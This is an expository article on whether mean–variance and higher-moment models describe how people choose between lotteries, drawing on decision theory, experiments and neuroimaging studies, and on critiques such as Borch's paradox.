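# Do mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis predict how people choose between gambles?

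## Gambles, moments and what it means to predict a choice

In decision research, a lottery, or gamble, is an option with a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. A ticket that pays 100 euros with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise is a lottery. So is a share, an insurance policy or a job with an uncertain bonus, once someone assigns numbers to its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Moments are summary statistics of the outcomes. The mean is their average, the variance measures how far they spread around it, the skewness measures whether that spread is lopsided, and the kurtosis measures how much of it comes from extreme outcomes. A moment model assumes that people value a lottery by a weighted sum of its moments and tend to choose the option with the higher value.

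Harry Markowitz and James Tobin developed the version with only mean and variance in the 1950s, and it became a foundation of portfolio theory and of the standard account of how markets price risky assets. Later economists added skewness because returns on real assets are rarely symmetric, and neuroscientists have looked for brain regions whose activity tracks variance and skewness. Moment models are appealing because they summarize a gamble in a few numbers. Fully describing a lottery with nine outcomes takes seventeen numbers (nine outcomes and eight probabilities, which determine the ninth), while a moment model uses two, three or four. But the model gives the same value to any two lotteries that share those moments, however different they look to the person choosing. If people react to features that the moments don't capture, the model will rank some options wrongly even when its weights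 are perfectly estimated.

### The moments of a lottery

Take a lottery with outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Its mean and its central moments are

$$\mu = \sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad \mu_k = \sum_i p_i (x_i - \mu)^k .$$

The second central moment, $\mu_2$, is the variance, usually written $\sigma^2$; its square root $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Cubing a deviation keeps its sign, so $\mu_3$ is positive when the long tail lies above the mean and negative when it lies below. The fourth power discards the sign and inflates the largest deviations. Dividing out the scale gives the standardised versions, skewness and kurtosis:

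$$S = \frac{\mu_3}{\sigma^3}, \qquad K = \frac{\mu_4}{\sigma^4}.$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some authors subtract that 3 and report "excess" kurtosis; the figures below leave it in.

The running example is a pair of lotteries. L pays 80 with probability 0.9 and 180 with probability 0.1. M pays 100 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1. The mean of L is 72 + 18 = 90, so its outcomes lie 10 below and 90 above the mean, and its variance is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 8,100 = 900. The outcomes of M lie 10 above and 90 below, which gives the same mean and variance. Because the deviations differ only in sign, L and M have the same even central moments and differ only in odd ones, such as the third, which measures skewness.

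| | L | M |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 80 (0.9), 180 (0.1) | 100 (0.9), 0 (0.1) |
| Mean | 90 | 90 |
| Variance | 900 | 900 |
| Third central moment | 72,000 | −72,000 |
| Fourth central moment | 6,570,000 | 6,570,000 |
| Skewness | +2.67 | −2.67 |
| Kurtosis | 8.11 | 8.11 |

This is a matched pair, meaning two lotteries that agree on some moments and differ on another. In *An experimental methodology testing for prudence and third-order preferences*, Ebert and Wiesen (2009) call pairs like this one Mao pairs, after Mao's 1970 survey of company managers, and prove that the two lotteries always have opposite skewness and equal kurtosis. The example in Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's *Salience and Skewness Preferences* is the same pair with every payoff multiplied by 1.2.

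Multiplying L's payoffs by 1.2 leaves its skewness at 2.67 but raises its third central moment from 72,000 to about 124,400. Researchers differ in which measure they put into their models. Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2011) use skewness in *Deconstructing risk*, while Spiliopoulos and Hertwig use the third central moment in *Nonlinear decision weights or moment-based preferences?* The choice matters whenever gambles differ in variance. Let N pay 85 with probability 0.9 and 135 with probability 0.1. N has the same mean, skewness and kurtosis as L, but its variance is 225, a quarter of L's. In a model that uses standardised moments, L and N differ only in variance, so anyone who picks L likes variance. But the third central moment of N is only 9,000, so in a model that uses raw moments, a person could dislike variance and still pick L because of its larger third moment.

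### From a value to a probability of choice

The linear moment model assigns lottery $X$ the value

$$V(X) = \mu + a\,\sigma^2 + b\,S + c\,K ,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights that the researcher estimates from choices. A negative $a$ means a dislike of variance, and a positive $b$ means skewness seeking. Setting $c$ to zero gives the mean–variance–skewness model that Symmonds and colleagues use, and setting $b$ to zero as well gives the model of Markowitz and Tobin. For L and M everything cancels except skewness: $V(L) - V(M) = 5.33\,b$. The mean–variance model therefore has nothing to offer on this pair, and the model with skewness reduces to the sign and size of a single weight.

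People are not perfectly consistent, and the same person may choose L on Monday and M on Tuesday. Most studies handle this with the logit rule, which turns a difference in value into a probability:

$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta\,[V(X) - V(Y)]}} .$$

The parameter $\theta$ measures how sharply a person responds to differences in value. At $\theta = 0$ the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as $\theta$ grows they choose the higher-value option almost every time. If $b = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the difference in value is 2.67, and the rule predicts that the person takes L about 79% of the time. When two lotteries have equal value, the prediction is 50% for any $\theta$.

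A prediction of 79% describes one person's tendency. If 60% of a group choose L, every member may lean slightly towards it, or six in ten may firmly prefer L while the others firmly prefer M. A single set of weights fitted to the whole group would obscure this difference. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig therefore let each person have separate weights, and let some people follow a moment model while others follow a different rule entirely.

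### Expected utility, spreads and dominance

Expected utility is the older and more general alternative. It gives every outcome a utility $u(x)$ and values the lottery at the probability-weighted average, $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$. A concave utility function, which flattens as $x$ grows, makes a person risk-averse. With $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, L is worth as much as a sure 88.2 and M as much as a sure 81, so someone with this utility function picks L without a separate taste for skewness. If someone needs 100 and has no use for more, their utility rises one for one up to 100 and is flat afterwards. This function is also concave, but it makes L worth 82 and M worth 90, so this person picks M.

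The idea of a mean-preserving spread, from Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), *Increasing Risk*, explains why two risk-averse people can disagree about L and M. In the discrete case, a spread takes some probability from two inner outcomes and moves one share to a lower outcome and the other to a higher one, keeping the mean the same. Going from N to L is such a step, because 0.9 of probability moves from 85 down to 80 and 0.1 moves from 135 up to 180. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that one lottery is riskier than another in this sense, through one or more such steps, exactly when every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser prefers the less risky one. Everyone with a concave utility function therefore ranks N at least as high as L.

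A mean-preserving spread always raises the variance, but one gamble can have a higher variance than another with the same mean without being a spread of it. L and M have equal variance, so neither is a spread of the other, and by the same theorem some risk-averse people will prefer L and others M.

Stochastic dominance requires even less knowledge of the person choosing. One lottery dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every outcome level and more likely to reach some. Raising L's top prize from 180 to 300 creates a lottery that dominates L, since the change can't make anyone who likes money worse off, but it also raises the variance from 900 to 4,356. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain more generally that improving a lottery outcome by outcome can increase its variance. Neither L nor M dominates the other, because L is more likely to pay at least 80 and M is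 more likely to pay at least 100.

### Three claims that travel together

Defenders of moments often conflate three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that people dislike variance. The second is that some fixed set of weights on moments fits people's choices. The third and strongest is that a choice between two prospects depends only on their first few moments, which Ebert and Wiesen call "moment preferences". For this reason, *Chasing Tails* (Kagan, Hyndman and Davis, 2026), an experiment on waiting times, states the dislike of variance and the sufficiency of mean and variance as separate hypotheses.

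Dislike of variance appears to have the broadest support. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig regressed 37,720 choices from six data sets on the differences in mean, variance and raw skewness between the two options. The coefficient on variance was negative in all six, though in one they could not distinguish it from zero. This result is an average over the lotteries in those data sets, so it does not establish whether people would choose the lower-variance option in a pair that differs only in variance.

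Fitted weights on the moments can also match people's choices well when moments have little to do with how they choose. In most collections of lotteries, those with higher variance tend to have worse minimums, and those with positive skewness tend to offer a small chance of a large prize. Someone who avoids bad minimums will then look variance-averse, and a moment model will fit that person's choices tolerably until the researcher adds lotteries in which higher variance doesn't go with a worse minimum.

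We can test the claim that nothing else matters with two lotteries that share all four moments. Lottery G pays 0, 40 or 80 with probabilities 1/16, 10/16 and 5/16. Lottery H pays 20, 60 or 100 with probabilities 5/16, 10/16 and 1/16. Both have a mean of 50, a variance of 500, a skewness of zero and a kurtosis of 2.6. A model that uses only these moments must give them equal value, so the logit rule predicts an even split whatever the weights. But G has a small chance of paying nothing, while H always pays at least 20. If people reliably preferred one of them, no choice of weights could make the model fit. The pair also shows that a lottery can have zero skewness without being symmetric.

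### How researchers put the models to the test

A matched pair isolates one moment, which ordinary gambles seldom do. Consider bets that pay $1/p$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Each has a mean of 1. Moving from a one-in-ten chance of 10 to a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 raises the skewness from 2.67 to 9.85, but it also raises the variance from 9 to 99, so a bettor who prefers the long shot may be after either. Ebert, in *On skewed risks in economic models and experiments*, solved the construction problem for two-outcome lotteries by expressing them in terms of their first three moments. If $q$ is the probability of the lower payoff, then

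$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{S}{2\sqrt{4+S^2}}, \qquad x_{\text{low}} = \mu - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad x_{\text{high}} = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} .$$

A mean of 90, a standard deviation of 30 and a skewness of 8/3 give $q = 0.9$ and payoffs of 80 and 180, which is gamble L. Flipping the sign of the skewness gives gamble M.

The mean, variance and skewness of a two-outcome lottery determine it, so its kurtosis is always $1 + S^2$, and varying kurtosis separately requires a third outcome. Two-outcome lotteries also cannot refute the claim that only the first three moments matter, because two different ones never share all three. Pairs matched on mean and variance also differ in more than skewness. L and M have different worst outcomes (80 against 0), best outcomes (180 against 100) and most likely outcomes (80 against 100). A person who picks L may be seeking skewness or may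 just be avoiding the chance of getting 0.

Fitting models to a whole data set covers more lotteries and allows rival models to be compared. Symmonds and colleagues gave 23 people 180 choices each between a sure sum and a pie-chart gamble, with variance and skewness varied independently across 60 gambles. They scored each model by the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of misfit, so lower scores are better. The mean alone scored 4,139, mean and variance 3,599, and mean, variance and skewness 3,431; an expected-utility model with a power function scored 3,760. The three-moment model also beat a version of cumulative prospect theory, in which people can weight probabilities unevenly. This is good evidence for moments, but only within a narrow design. Every gamble had nearly the same mean, and one option was always certain. No probability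 fell below 0.1, so the experiment could not show how people treat rare outcomes.

Any such score also uses the same choices to set the weights and to judge the result, and a penalty for parameters corrects for this only roughly. Out-of-sample prediction removes the overlap. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig divided each data set into three parts, fitted the models on two and scored them on the third. A model's score was the average probability it assigned to the choices people made. They treated a gap of less than 0.01 between two models, about one extra correct choice in a hundred, as too small to matter. The held-out choices came from the same experiments as the fitted ones, so this was an easier test than predicting choices among lotteries of a new shape.

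### Described and experienced lotteries

All of this assumes that people know the probabilities. In decisions from description, the experimenter states them as numbers or shows them in a pie chart. In decisions from experience, people see only two buttons, press each as often as they like to sample its outcomes, and then choose one. People behave as if they give rare outcomes too much weight for their probability when the probabilities are stated, and too little after sampling.

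Part of the gap is sampling error. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig cite a meta-analysis of 55 data sets in which people drew a median of 14 samples before choosing between a risky and a safe option, and 22 when both options were risky. In about a third of the trials, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. Someone who draws seven times from L has a 48% chance of never seeing the 180, in which case L looks like a sure 80, with no variance or skewness. Researchers who fit moment models to sampled lotteries therefore compute the moments from the outcomes each person saw. The gap shrinks with larger samples but remains even in trials where people saw every outcome as often as its true probability implied.

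The difference between choices from described and sampled options also appears when the outcomes are delays instead of money. In the two studies of *What the Future Holds and When*, people chose between a sure delay and a lottery over delays. When the shorter delay was rare, they took the lottery more often if they had read its probabilities than if they had learned them by sampling. Applying evidence from sampling to options whose outcomes and probabilities are listed therefore requires care, whether the outcomes are payments or delays.

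## The view that a few moments are enough

In 1952, Markowitz conjectured that for many investing institutions, choosing portfolios by mean and variance was "reasonable as a working hypothesis and a working maxim" (quoted in Markowitz, 1991). The hypothesis is that investors choose this way, and the maxim is that they should. Defenders of moments have argued for both, and people often treat evidence for the maxim as evidence for the hypothesis. Markowitz mostly had mutual funds in mind, and he restricted the conjecture to institutions that dislike risk and avoid gambling.

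The theoretical defence of this view assumes that a sensible person maximises expected utility. In some cases, that person needs to know only the mean and variance of each gamble to choose between them.

### When mean and variance are exactly enough

One such case depends on the person's utility function. Suppose it is quadratic, $u(x) = x - x^2/2c$, for outcomes up to $c$. The average of $x^2$ is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, so

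$$E[u(X)] = \mu - \frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}{2c},$$

and nothing but the mean and variance enters. With $c = 200$, gambles L and M both come out at 67.5, even though one has a small chance of 180 and the other a small chance of nothing. The drawback is that this function peaks at $c$. Someone who had it would rather receive 200 than 250.

In the other case, every gamble on offer is a shifted and stretched copy of the same distribution, so each can be written $\mu + \sigma Z$ with the same $Z$. Statisticians call such a set of distributions a location-scale family. The normal distributions form one, and the uniform distributions form another. Within a family, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ determine the whole distribution, and therefore its expected utility under any utility function. L and N belong to one family, because both equal $90 + \sigma Z$ with a $Z$ that is $-1/3$ with probability 0.9 and 3 with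 probability 0.1. M does not, because its long tail points the other way.

In *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk*, Tobin (1958) studied an investor dividing wealth between cash and a risky asset, which is also a location-scale problem. If a share $s$ goes into an asset with return $R$ and the rest earns nothing, each unit of wealth grows to $1 + sR$. Changing $s$ only shifts and stretches the distribution of $R$, so mean and standard deviation are enough for any investor and any distribution of returns, however skewed.

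In a location-scale family, expected utility is a function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but not necessarily the weighted sum $\mu + a\sigma^2$. If outcomes are normal and utility is $-e^{-rx}$, the person does rank options by such a sum, $\mu - r\sigma^2/2$, so the weight on variance is $-r/2$ for every option.

*Mean-Variance Utility* repeats the common view that mean–variance choice and expected utility are incompatible unless utility is quadratic or returns are normal. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, replied that critics confuse sufficient conditions with necessary ones. Either condition guarantees perfect agreement, but an investor can do very well with less than perfect agreement.

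### Approximating any utility function

The argument for approximate agreement uses a Taylor expansion, which replaces a smooth function near a point with a polynomial whose coefficients come from the function's derivatives there. Expanding $u$ around the mean of the gamble and averaging over the outcomes gives

$$E[u(X)] \approx u(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}u''(\mu)\,\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}u'''(\mu)\,\mu_3 + \tfrac{1}{24}u''''(\mu)\,\mu_4 .$$

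The term in $u'$ drops out because deviations from the mean average to zero. For square-root or logarithmic utility, the second derivative is negative, the third positive and the fourth negative. Someone with such a utility function will therefore tend to dislike variance, prefer a long upper tail and dislike extreme outcomes, without a separate taste for moments.

The next table applies the expansion to L and M for a person with square-root utility. Each entry is the guaranteed amount that the person would value as highly as the gamble.

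| Terms used | L | M |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Adding the third moment | 88.6 | 86.4 |
| Adding the fourth moment | 87.9 | 85.7 |
| Exact expected utility | 88.2 | 81.0 |

The four-moment estimate is within 0.3 of the exact figure for L but still almost 5 too high for M, because the square root falls steeply near zero and a polynomial centred on 90 approximates it poorly there. Adding the third moment does rank the two gambles correctly, but this isn't guaranteed. *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference* shows that a risk-averse investor may prefer the project with the lower mean, higher variance and lower skewness.

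The expansion supports a model slightly different from the linear moment model, because its weights depend on the mean. With square-root utility, variance lowers a gamble's value by about $\sigma^2/4\mu$ in money, so a variance of 900 lowers the value of a gamble with a mean of 90 by 2.5, but that of a gamble with a mean of 900 by only 0.25. A fixed weight $a$ is reasonable when all the gambles have similar means and doubtful when they don't. The expansion also contains the raw third moment, not the standardised skewness. Symmonds, Moran and colleagues used standardised skewness in 2011 but switched to raw moments for this reason in *The chronometry of risk processing in the human cortex* (2013).

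In *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, Markowitz (2012) describes how he and Haim Levy tested the approximation on real portfolios in a 1979 paper. They treated the annual returns of each of 149 investment companies as a probability distribution, calculated its exact expected utility and the two-moment approximation, and correlated the two across companies. The correlation was 0.997 with logarithmic utility and 0.999 with square-root utility. Of all the functions they tried, only three exponential ones fell below 0.997, with correlations of 0.949, 0.855 and 0.447 as risk aversion rose. Levy and Markowitz dismissed the last as pathological because an investor with that function would prefer a sure 10% return to a coin flip between no gain and a blank check.

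The approximation was worse for more spread-out distributions. Under logarithmic utility, the correlation was 0.880 for the annual returns of 97 single stocks, 0.995 for monthly returns, which vary less, and 0.998 for annual returns on small portfolios of five or six stocks. Later work mostly supported the approximation. *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984) extended the comparison from a finite list of distributions to all the portfolios an investor could build, and *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* found that the two methods often picked virtually identical portfolios. Markowitz also cites a study in which the approximation worked well for portfolios of ten call options each, and another in which it worked poorly for highly leveraged portfolios.

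Adding skewness seems to change little in this setting. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, worked out the best portfolio with the third-order term included and found that its composition was essentially the same as with mean and variance alone. Markowitz argues that people who favour expected tail loss, a measure of risk that averages the outcomes in the worst part of the distribution, should either explain why they reject expected utility or show that their measure approximates it better than variance does. In his view they never show this, though it would not take much work.

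These results are good evidence for the maxim. An investor who holds diversified funds and maximises expected utility loses almost nothing by looking only at mean and variance, and doesn't need to know their own utility function. The results are much weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because nobody in these studies chose anything. The researchers assumed an expected-utility maximiser and measured how well a formula approximated one. Even with a correlation of 0.997 across 149 funds, the formula could still be wrong about particular pairs. M, with its one-in-ten chance of losing everything, is also much further from a mutual fund than any of the distributions on which the approximation did well.

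### How many moments fix a lottery

Listed lotteries have fewer outcomes than portfolios, so a few moments can sometimes describe them completely. Whether they do depends on how many unknowns the lottery has.

A two-outcome lottery has three free parameters, the two payoffs and one probability, which is why Ebert's formulas can recover it from its mean, variance and skewness. If the payoffs are known in advance, fewer moments are enough. With three known payoffs, the mean and variance determine the lottery completely. Suppose a lottery can pay only 0, 50 or 100, and has a mean of 50 and a variance of 500. Because the probabilities sum to one, only two are free, and the mean and variance give two linear equations for them. The only solution is probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

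A lottery on $n$ known outcomes has $n - 1$ free probabilities, and fixing a moment removes one. With nine known outcomes, fixing four moments leaves four of the eight free probabilities undetermined, so lotteries can differ while all four moments stay the same.

G and H differ in this way. Their possible outcomes are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Five of the six probabilities can vary freely, so fixing four moments leaves one undetermined. Going from G to H changes the probabilities, in sixteenths, by −1, +5, −10, +10, −5 and +1. On any six equally spaced outcomes, a change in these proportions does not affect the mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis. The lowest moment that differs is the fifth, which is −12 million for G and +12 million for H. On nine equally spaced outcomes, the same pattern can start at the first, second, third or fourth outcome, and these four positions correspond to the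 four numbers that the moments leave undetermined.

Any consistent ranking of two-outcome lotteries is a function of their mean, variance and skewness, whether the person maximises expected utility, weights probabilities unevenly or looks only at the worst payoff. An experiment limited to such lotteries therefore cannot show that anything beyond these three moments matters.

Such an experiment can still reject the linear model, which assumes that the weight on variance is the same whatever the skewness. N and L have positive skewness and variances of 225 and 900. N's mirror image pays 95 with probability 0.9 and 45 with probability 0.1, and L's mirror image is M. The two gambles in each pair have the same mean and skewness, so the linear model predicts the same preference in both pairs. If a person chooses N over L 70% of the time, they should also choose N's mirror image over M 70% of the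 time. But for a person with square-root utility, N is worth 1.3 more than L, while its mirror image is worth 8.2 more than M, because only M carries a risk of getting nothing. Choices that followed this pattern would be evidence against fixed weights, although a more flexible function of the same three moments could still fit them.

### Moments as what people perceive

Psychologists have defended moments for a different reason. Coombs and Pruitt (1960) proposed that people see a gamble as an object with a few dimensions, much as they see a colour as having brightness and hue. Pollatsek (1971), in *The Inconsistency of Expected Utility Theory with Certain Classes of Single-Peaked Preference*, sets out their version for two-outcome gambles. The dimensions are expectation, variance and skewness, and if $p$ is the chance of the better outcome, the skewness is

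$$S = \frac{1 - 2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

so a taste for skewness is also a taste for certain odds. Each person has an ideal amount of variance and an ideal amount of skewness, and likes a gamble less the further it lies from the ideal on either side. Coombs and Pruitt called this folding, because the preference order is what you get by folding the dimension at the ideal point.

Most of their subjects ranked gambles in orders consistent with folding, in which preference falls on either side of an ideal level. But the ideal skewness changed with the variance, and the ideal variance changed with the skewness. This is a problem for a weighted sum of moments, in which someone who likes skewness always prefers more of it and the weight on skewness doesn't depend on the variance.

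Pollatsek proved that this psychology can conflict with expected utility. If a gamble's mean and variance stay fixed while its skewness rises without limit, the gamble approaches its own mean for certain, plus a tiny chance of an enormous prize, and its expected utility approaches a value at least as high as that of the sure mean. An expected-utility maximiser with a finite ideal skewness prefers the ideal gamble to these extreme ones, so they must also prefer it to the sure mean. If that holds for every mean and variance, and the ideal skewness never exceeds some fixed bound, their utility function has to curve upwards and they should always want more variance. Someone who has such ideals but doesn't always want more variance therefore can't be maximising expected utility.

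The evidence that people have such ideals is shaky. About 60% of Coombs and Pruitt's subjects had single-peaked preferences for skewness, but Slovic, Lichtenstein and Edwards found 11% in 1965, and Pollatsek found 30% in an experiment that held the range of outcomes constant instead of the variance. Slovic and his colleagues suspected that boredom had raised Coombs and Pruitt's figure, since they had tested people in groups with gambles that nobody played. When Slovic's team ran a comparison, similar conditions produced more single-peaked preferences than individual sessions in which people often played the gambles. If boredom is the explanation, people may fall back on moments when they don't much care about the result. Pollatsek considered the comparison only tentative because it changed several things at once.

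Research on perceived risk followed a similar course. In 1970, Pollatsek and Tversky proposed that people judge a gamble's riskiness by a linear combination of its mean and variance. According to *An Axiomatic Theory of Conjoint, Expected Risk*, Coombs and Bowen showed soon afterwards that this measure did not adequately fit the data.

More recently, Bayrak and Hey (2020), in *Decisions under Risk*, proposed that people care about expected utility and also about the dispersion and skewness of the utilities, not of the money. For example, L and M have the same standard deviation in money, 30. Under square-root utility, L's outcomes are worth 8.9 and 13.4 and M's are worth 10 and 0, so the standard deviation of utility is 1.3 for L and 3 for M. M also has the lower average utility. An earlier model of the same type, in *A Theory of Decision-Making Under Risk as a Tradeoff between Expected Utility*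 (2014), ties the additional terms to disappointment when an outcome's utility falls short of the expected utility, elation when it exceeds it, and attraction or aversion to skewed gambles. With two parameters beyond expected utility, the model can account for people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

These models are more plausible than ones that use moments of money, since they let the hundredth euro matter less than the first. They are also harder to test, because a researcher has to estimate a person's utility function before calculating any moment. This removes the original attraction of moments, which was that anyone could calculate them from the gamble alone.

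### Moment models in the brain scanner

In 2011 Symmonds and colleagues argued that choices alone could not distinguish expected utility from a moment model, because preferences over enough moments can imitate any utility function. So they scanned the brains of their 23 participants, looking for activity that tracked variance and skewness. Activity in the right posterior parietal cortex rose with a gamble's variance. Activity in the ventral striatum and anterior insula rose as skewness became more positive, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose as it became more negative. They found no region where activity tracked skewness over its whole range.

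They took this as strong evidence that the brain works with summary statistics. But a moment model, like expected utility, combines everything into a single value for the gamble, and the researchers found no brain region whose activity followed that value, even at a lenient threshold. So the scans don't favour one model's final step over the other's. Variance is also correlated with other measures of spread, such as the distance between the best and worst outcomes. In their 2013 paper, Symmonds and colleagues thought it unlikely that people explicitly compute a variance, and proposed that they quickly assess spread in a way that variance approximates.

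The choices are better evidence for the model than the scans are. Adding skewness to mean and variance improved the penalised fit for 17 of the 23 people in the 2011 experiment. In the 2013 experiment, 15 people each made 252 choices between a sure £4.50 and a four-outcome gamble worth about £6 on average. The Akaike score, where lower is better, fell from 4,909 with the mean alone to 3,778 with variance added and 3,642 with skewness added as well.

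Wright, Symmonds and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable Influences of Skewness and Valence on Economic Choice and Neural Activity*, tested losses as well as gains. Each of 27 people made 200 choices between a four-outcome lottery and a sure sum equal to the lottery's mean. The mean was a gain of £12 in half the trials and a loss of £12 in the other half. A mean–variance model predicted 59% of the choices. A model that added skewness, and allowed the weight on variance to differ between gains and losses, predicted 73%. It also outperformed expected utility and several versions of prospect theory, including cumulative prospect theory.

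The 73% is a measure of fit, since the paper describes no test on held-out choices. Participants took the lottery in 61% of trials when it was negatively skewed and in 29% when it was positively skewed. A much simpler rule, gambling if the skew is negative and otherwise taking the sure sum, would therefore have matched about 66% of choices with no weights to estimate. A negatively skewed lottery usually pays more than its mean, so people who only wanted a good chance of beating £12 would have behaved in much the same way.

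The results also partly conflict with the winning model. Variance affected choices only when the lottery was negatively skewed, but the model is a weighted sum with a single weight on variance for all gains, so it cannot represent this interaction. Cumulative prospect theory may also have lost partly because participants behaved unusually in this task. Prospect theory grew out of the observation that people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, but these participants did the reverse, taking 51% of the gambles over gains and 39% of those over losses.

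The studies disagree about whether people prefer positive or negative skewness. In the London experiments, 15 of 23 people in 2011 preferred negative skewness, as did Wright's participants on average, while the 2013 group split 7 to 8. Wu, Bossaerts and Knutson (2011), in *The Affective Impact of Financial Skewness on Neural Activity and Choice*, found the opposite at Stanford. Their 19 participants preferred a 12.5% chance of winning $7, with a loss of $1 otherwise, to the reverse gamble with a 12.5% chance of losing $7. They also liked variance, preferring a coin flip for $2.75 to one for $1. Differences in design could explain the disagreement. The Stanford gambles mixed gains with losses, and participants had watched them play out 196 times before ranking them, so they were choosing partly from experience.

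Sample size is the other obvious explanation. If 15 of 23 people prefer negative skewness, the share in the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 81%. Collecting 180 choices from each person gives a good estimate of that person's weights but doesn't narrow this range. When model scores are added up over participants, a few people with very consistent habits can decide the total, so the count of 17 out of 23 is better evidence about people in general than the summed score. The participants in the three London studies were also young, with average ages between 24 and 31. In the two later studies, as in the 2011 one, no probability fell below 0.1 and the mean of the gambles hardly varied, apart from the switch between gains and losses in Wright's experiment. The three studies show that skewness helps to describe the choices of small groups under those conditions.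 Spiliopoulos and Hertwig used far more data to test whether the same weights would predict other choices.

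## The objection from dominance and expected utility

Moment models also face an objection that doesn't depend on data. Suppose a person values a lottery at its mean minus 0.01 times its variance, and someone offers them a free ticket with a 10% chance of 200 and a 90% chance of nothing. The ticket has a mean of 20 and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 200² = 3,600, so its value is 20 − 36 = −16. Having no ticket has a value of zero, so the model ranks it above having the ticket, even though the person can't lose money by taking the ticket. With the logit rule and $\theta = 0.5$, the model predicts that they take it about three times in 10,000.

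A smaller weight on variance only makes the problem appear at a larger prize, because the mean grows in proportion to the prize while the variance grows with its square. At 10% odds and a weight of 0.01, the ticket's value is highest for a prize of about 56 and is negative for any prize above 111. With a weight of 0.0001, it is negative above 11,111. Gamble L's value under the 0.01 model also falls, from 81 to 58, when its top prize rises from 180 to 300. Under that model, raising any outcome that is already more than 50 above the mean lowers the lottery's value.

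*How Useful is Statistical Skewness of Financial Data in Decision Making?* (Baumann, 2023) describes models that subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. These models still rank a free ticket below no ticket when the chance of winning is small enough, whatever the size of the prize. If the multiple is 0.1, this happens whenever the chance is below about 1%, even if the prize is a million.

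### Borch's paradox

In 1969 the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch argued that every trade-off between mean and variance fails in this way. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate his argument with a person who considers only mean and variance and is indifferent between a mean of 10 with a variance of 225 and a mean of 20 with a variance of 625. A coin flip between 25 and −5 has the first mean and variance, and a coin flip between 45 and −5 has the second. Anyone who likes money would prefer the second coin flip, because it has the same chance of losing 5 but a larger possible gain.

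Borch gave formulas that produce such a pair from any two combinations with different means and different standard deviations. Both lotteries pay $x$ with probability $1-p$, and otherwise one pays $y_1$ and the other $y_2$. If $k = (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)/(\mu_1-\mu_2)$ is the gap in standard deviation divided by the gap in mean, the formulas simplify to

$$x = \mu_1 - \frac{\sigma_1}{k}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+k^2}, \qquad y_i = \mu_i + k\,\sigma_i .$$

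The argument applies to any rule, linear or not, under which a higher mean can exactly compensate for a higher variance. The 0.01 model, for instance, rates a mean of 20 with a variance of 2,000 as equal to getting nothing, but the formulas give a gamble with that mean and variance that offers a one-in-six chance of 120 and no risk of loss. Borch concluded that indifference curves between mean and variance cannot exist. He kept teaching mean–variance analysis but told students that it "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

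Johnstone and Lindley think Borch claimed too much. His proof shows that a sensible person can't be indifferent between *all* pairs of lotteries with the two given combinations of mean and variance, but they may still be indifferent between some of those pairs. Johnstone and Lindley also recount a 1977 reply by Baron, who pointed out that a person who judges every possible lottery by mean and variance must have quadratic utility, which eventually falls as money increases. Someone with $u(x) = 70x - x^2$ is indifferent between the two coin flips, because 25 and 45 lie equally far from the peak at 35 and give the same utility. Borch's pairs can't be constructed if no lottery on offer pays more than the peak amount. Johnstone and Lindley stress that this limit has to apply to every possible payoff, not just to the mean.

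Baron's reply doesn't protect the linear moment model, because that model isn't quadratic utility. Johnstone and Lindley test mean–variance rules against what they call Buridan's axiom, that someone indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting chance pick one of them. The 0.01 model gives a value of zero both to nothing and to a one-in-six chance of 120. Flipping a coin between them gives a one-in-twelve chance of 120, with a mean of 10, a variance of 1,100 and a value of −1. The value falls because the variance of a mixture includes a term for the gap between the two means. Among mean–variance rules, only quadratic utility satisfies the axiom across all lotteries. Limiting the choice to normal distributions doesn't avoid the problem, because a coin flip between two of them is generally not normal.

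In 1969, Levy and Sarnat proposed a simpler repair: discard every dominated option, then compare the means and variances of the rest. This makes the free ticket the preferred choice when the only alternative is nothing, but it can make preferences circular. Suppose the options are a 10% chance of 200, a 10% chance of 50 and a sure payment of 1. The chance of 200 is preferred to the chance of 50 because it dominates it. In the 0.01 model, the chance of 50 is worth 2.75, so it is preferred to the sure 1. But the sure 1 is preferred to the chance of 200, which is worth −16.

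### Adding skewness

Adding a taste for skewness raises the value of the free ticket, which has a long upper tail, but doesn't solve the problem. The ticket's standardised skewness is 2.67, so a weight of 6 on skewness adds exactly the 16 points needed to bring its value up to zero. But standardised skewness doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so a ticket with a 10% chance of 400 still has a value of −88. The new term also creates a worse error, because the model now ranks some sure losses above doing nothing. A lottery that loses 10 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1 has a mean of −9.9, but its skewness is also 2.67, so its value is about +6.

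Baumann points out that skewness does not measure whether the outcomes are good. Reversing the sign of every payoff in a positively skewed lottery with only losses gives a negatively skewed lottery with only gains.

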